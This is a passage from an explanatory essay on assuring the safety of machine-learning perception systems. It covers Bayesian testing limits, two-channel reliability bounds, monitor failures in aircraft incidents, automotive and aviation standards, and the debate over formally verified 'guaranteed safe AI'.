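Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the testing required to a quarter of the classical figure, while weak evidence raises it to nearly twice that figure. No number of miles supports a claim stricter than ε, because the engineers' belief gives no reason to expect anything better.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes formal verification of neural networks as one kind of evidence on which to base θ. But θ is confidence about deaths on real roads, so a perception proof justifies a value of 90% only if the engineers also have good evidence for the other conditions in the table above. Zhao and colleagues base their own 90% on a simple safety system that backs up the machine-learning components and is easier to verify.

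The method also assumes that the test can reveal the failures that matter. The same people often choose the test routes and write S, so the routes and S may both leave out the same situation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this problem for software in general, where a long run of successes may mean only that the procedure for generating tests systematically misses the inputs that cause failures.

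Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car is safe. They think there is a 5% chance that it has a dangerous fault the test can reveal, and a 5% chance that it has one the test cannot. Endless failure-free driving would rule out the first fault but not the second, so their confidence would approach 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7%. More driving on the same routes could not raise it past that limit, but test situations from a different source might. A few failures during testing can also increase confidence, presumably because they show that the tests can find faults.

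Another assumption is that the tests are independent of each other. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined a nuclear plant's protection system and found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They derived limits that allow for doubt about independence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

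### A component that is "possibly perfect"

A proof covers every case in the specification, while a safety requirement usually sets a maximum failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, connect the two through the probability that a component is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it operates.

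A software component is correct if it meets its written requirements, but it is perfect only if those requirements are also the right ones. A proof of correctness is therefore evidence of perfection, but the assessor still has to judge how likely the component is to be imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect component fails on every demand, so the probability of failure on a given demand equals the probability that the component is imperfect. In practice, the probability of failure will usually be lower.

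The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody was willing to claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it is at least plausible to claim that its design has no faults.

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two such systems, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, both may fail together far more often than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by combining two different kinds of event:

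1. The whole system fails only if the complex channel, A, fails and the simple channel, B, also fails. A perfect B never fails, so B must be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once the two probabilities are known, it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
4. The chance that the system fails is therefore at most P_A × P_B, where P_A is the chance that A fails on a demand and P_B is the chance that B is imperfect.

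Assessors don't know these probabilities exactly, and their doubts about A and B may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may start to wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a further probability, C, that something common to both channels is wrong. The bound becomes

C + P_A × P_B.

They consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B plausible and conservative, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even with a 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the risk is fifty times lower than with the complex channel alone. Reducing P_B to 10⁻⁴ would only halve the total, because C would remain.

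Another method uses confidence levels instead of C. If assessors are 95% confident that P_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that P_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, further examines the links between assessors' beliefs, using a "quasi-perfect" channel.

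A neural network that interprets camera images is a poor candidate for the simple channel. One real situation in which it makes a critical mistake is enough to make it imperfect, and few engineers would be confident that no such situation exists. It makes more sense as channel A, with a simple lidar-based emergency brake as channel B. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the brake's design is imperfect, the product of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁵. But if dirt or heavy rain blinds both sensors on one demand in 10,000, the probability of that shared failure is ten times the product, and verifying the brake more thoroughly would hardly reduce the overall risk.

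### A monitor that worked as specified

Littlewood and Rushby also consider simple monitors that watch a complex system and raise an alarm when it misbehaves. Such a monitor can act when it shouldn't, as one did on American Airlines Flight 903 on 12 May 1997. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, was in a series of stalls and rolling violently. Its monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

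The aircraft really was rolling, and the monitor had applied its rule correctly. A proof that it did so would have succeeded. But an aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees per second was an omitted state, or at least one for which the rule gave the wrong answer.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that assessors should measure how often the monitor's rule gives the right answer, rather than include the rule's quality in the probability that the monitor is perfect. Their reason is that a rule about sensor data is a model of the outside world and may work well in some situations and badly in others. The same argument applies equally to g and λ in a perception proof. Although the solver's work can support a claim of perfection, the match between the specification and the world can support only a failure rate.

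A second incident, involving an Airbus A340 in February 2005, shows how to choose a better rule. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which bears directly on safety and would have revealed the problem much earlier. Similarly, a car's monitor might check whether the car could stop before the nearest surface its lidar detects, rather than whether the camera network satisfies its own rules.

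Rushby considers wrong requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. The blogger egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson, a prominent safety engineer, as making the stronger claim that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". A claim this broad is hard to check, but she and Rushby agree that requirements are the first place to look for problems.

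### What the standards require

The car industry has separate standards for systems that malfunction and systems that work as designed but are still dangerous. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where that assumption is wrong. A perception network that meets its proven specification and still causes a crash would usually come under ISO 21448.

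The ISO standard defines an "insufficiency of specification" as a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or an inability to deal with certain kinds of foreseeable misuse. The insufficiency leads to these problems when a "triggering condition" activates it. One of the standard's examples is a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign, which the system then can't process properly. The definition covers insufficiencies that nobody knows about yet, as well as those in requirements that engineers derive from the main specification.

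ISO 21448 has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios, and it calls for an evaluation of the remaining risk from the unknown ones. A proof over a listed state space can support the safety argument about known scenarios, but it offers little for unknown ones, where manufacturers need driving data and monitoring after release.

The standard's definitions don't set a numerical limit on risk, so the manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, and then a validation target to show that the vehicle meets it. One example is "No hazardous behaviour of the functionality during a Y hour endurance run". If the criterion were one hazardous event per 100,000 hours and the manufacturer wanted 95% confidence, Y would be about 300,000.

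A note in the standard also acknowledges that complete ground truth about a scene is available only in simulation.

ISO 21448 is under revision. According to ISO, the second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 edition still applies.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". It focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

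In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm give their interpretation of how engineers would use the standard. On their reading, safety requirements for an AI system should draw on a definition of its input space and on insufficiencies that appear during operation. Each requirement should be traceable to requirements for the data, and a modified system needs approval again before release.

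The main example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system may mistake an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway and offer the feature there. Under ISO 26262, the feature gets the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk from this mistake.

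Abbaspour and colleagues give sample requirements for the part that recognises the permitted roads: it should be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The system has to compute its confidence at least five times a second, so ten hours contain at least 180,000 results, and a 1% error rate would mean at least 1,800 mistakes. If each result counts as a classification, the 99% requirement therefore adds little to the ten-hour limit. Even with only one mistake every ten hours, the system in a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would make a mistake every 1,000 kilometres. Meeting their example target of one undesired event per million kilometres would require that no more than one in 1,000 of these mistakes lead to such an event.

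UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and lists topics that the argument has to address. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or proof. In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operational design domain of the machine-learning component as well as that of the whole system. In both cases a perception proof could serve as one piece of evidence, but the applicant would still have to defend the proof's specification.

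### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems far more general than a lane-keeping camera. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model. The world model plays much the same role as the state space and observation process in a perception proof, but it also covers the consequences of actions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this approach.

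The best argument for the proposal is that it makes the assumptions visible. People who rely on testing also assume that future situations will resemble the tests, but they rarely write that assumption down. Outsiders can inspect an explicit world model, dispute it and compare it with data. Like a camera model, it doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that can really happen.

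In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes that this can work for the threats that matter most. Like Smith, Dickson points to the gap between a proof's model and the physical world. Dickson argues that nobody has a model or measurements of something like a new pathogen's effects on the human body that come close to what a strong guarantee would need.

Engineers don't need to model the human body to prove that a machine never makes a sequence on a forbidden list, but the list may omit a dangerous sequence. It is easy to make a model of pixel noise wide enough to include the real noise, but much harder to do so for everything people might do with an AI system's advice. A model wide enough to include all of that might not allow a proof of anything useful.

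*The Moonrise Problem*, an essay named after the false alarm at Thule, begins by agreeing with Smith's objection but is more hopeful than Dickson. It holds that today's verification tools cannot prove that a warning system would cope with situations its designers never imagined, but that such a proof is possible in principle.

The proposed solution is to learn the world model from real data of many kinds, such as satellite images, radar readings and newspaper headlines. Engineers would not train the system on labelled examples of nuclear attacks. There are almost no real ones, and people who invent examples would leave out the same things as people who write specifications. They would instead search inside the trained model for whatever it uses to represent the start of a nuclear exchange, and then try to prove two things about it:

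- The representation captures a real pattern in the data, one that any better model would have to agree with wherever the old model had predicted correctly.
- Many different systems that learn to predict the same data, ideally including the human brain, would represent that pattern separately from everything else.

If both were true, the engineers would have a mathematical reason to think that the system's concept of a nuclear attack matched their own, without having to list every situation in which it must work.

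The plan depends on the large assumption that the model predicts real data well even in unfamiliar conditions. The author justifies this on the grounds that a model that can't do so is probably not very dangerous yet. But an early-warning system with a poor model can be dangerous, as the one at Thule was. For a perception system, this is close to assuming that the specification gap has already been closed. The author also accepts that the list of properties may be incomplete, and that a human concept can stop making sense. If manufacturers began to build vehicles of every type between a car and a lorry, for instance, there would be no right answer to whether a new vehicle was a car or a lorry. The system could at least in principle detect this and ask a person.

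One reader of the essay objected that nobody can estimate the probability of a moonrise problem. This is a serious difficulty for any safety claim that depends on p_out. Engineers can drive a car for 300,000 hours and count the failures. They can also restrict an aircraft's landing system to surveyed runways, so that most of what it encounters is in S. A general AI system has no comparable boundary, and if the harm could be catastrophic, its developers cannot wait for failures to measure their rate. An explicit world model would still help developers find mistakes in what they had written down, but critics of Dalrymple and colleagues rightly argue that auditing the model is much less likely to reveal what is missing.
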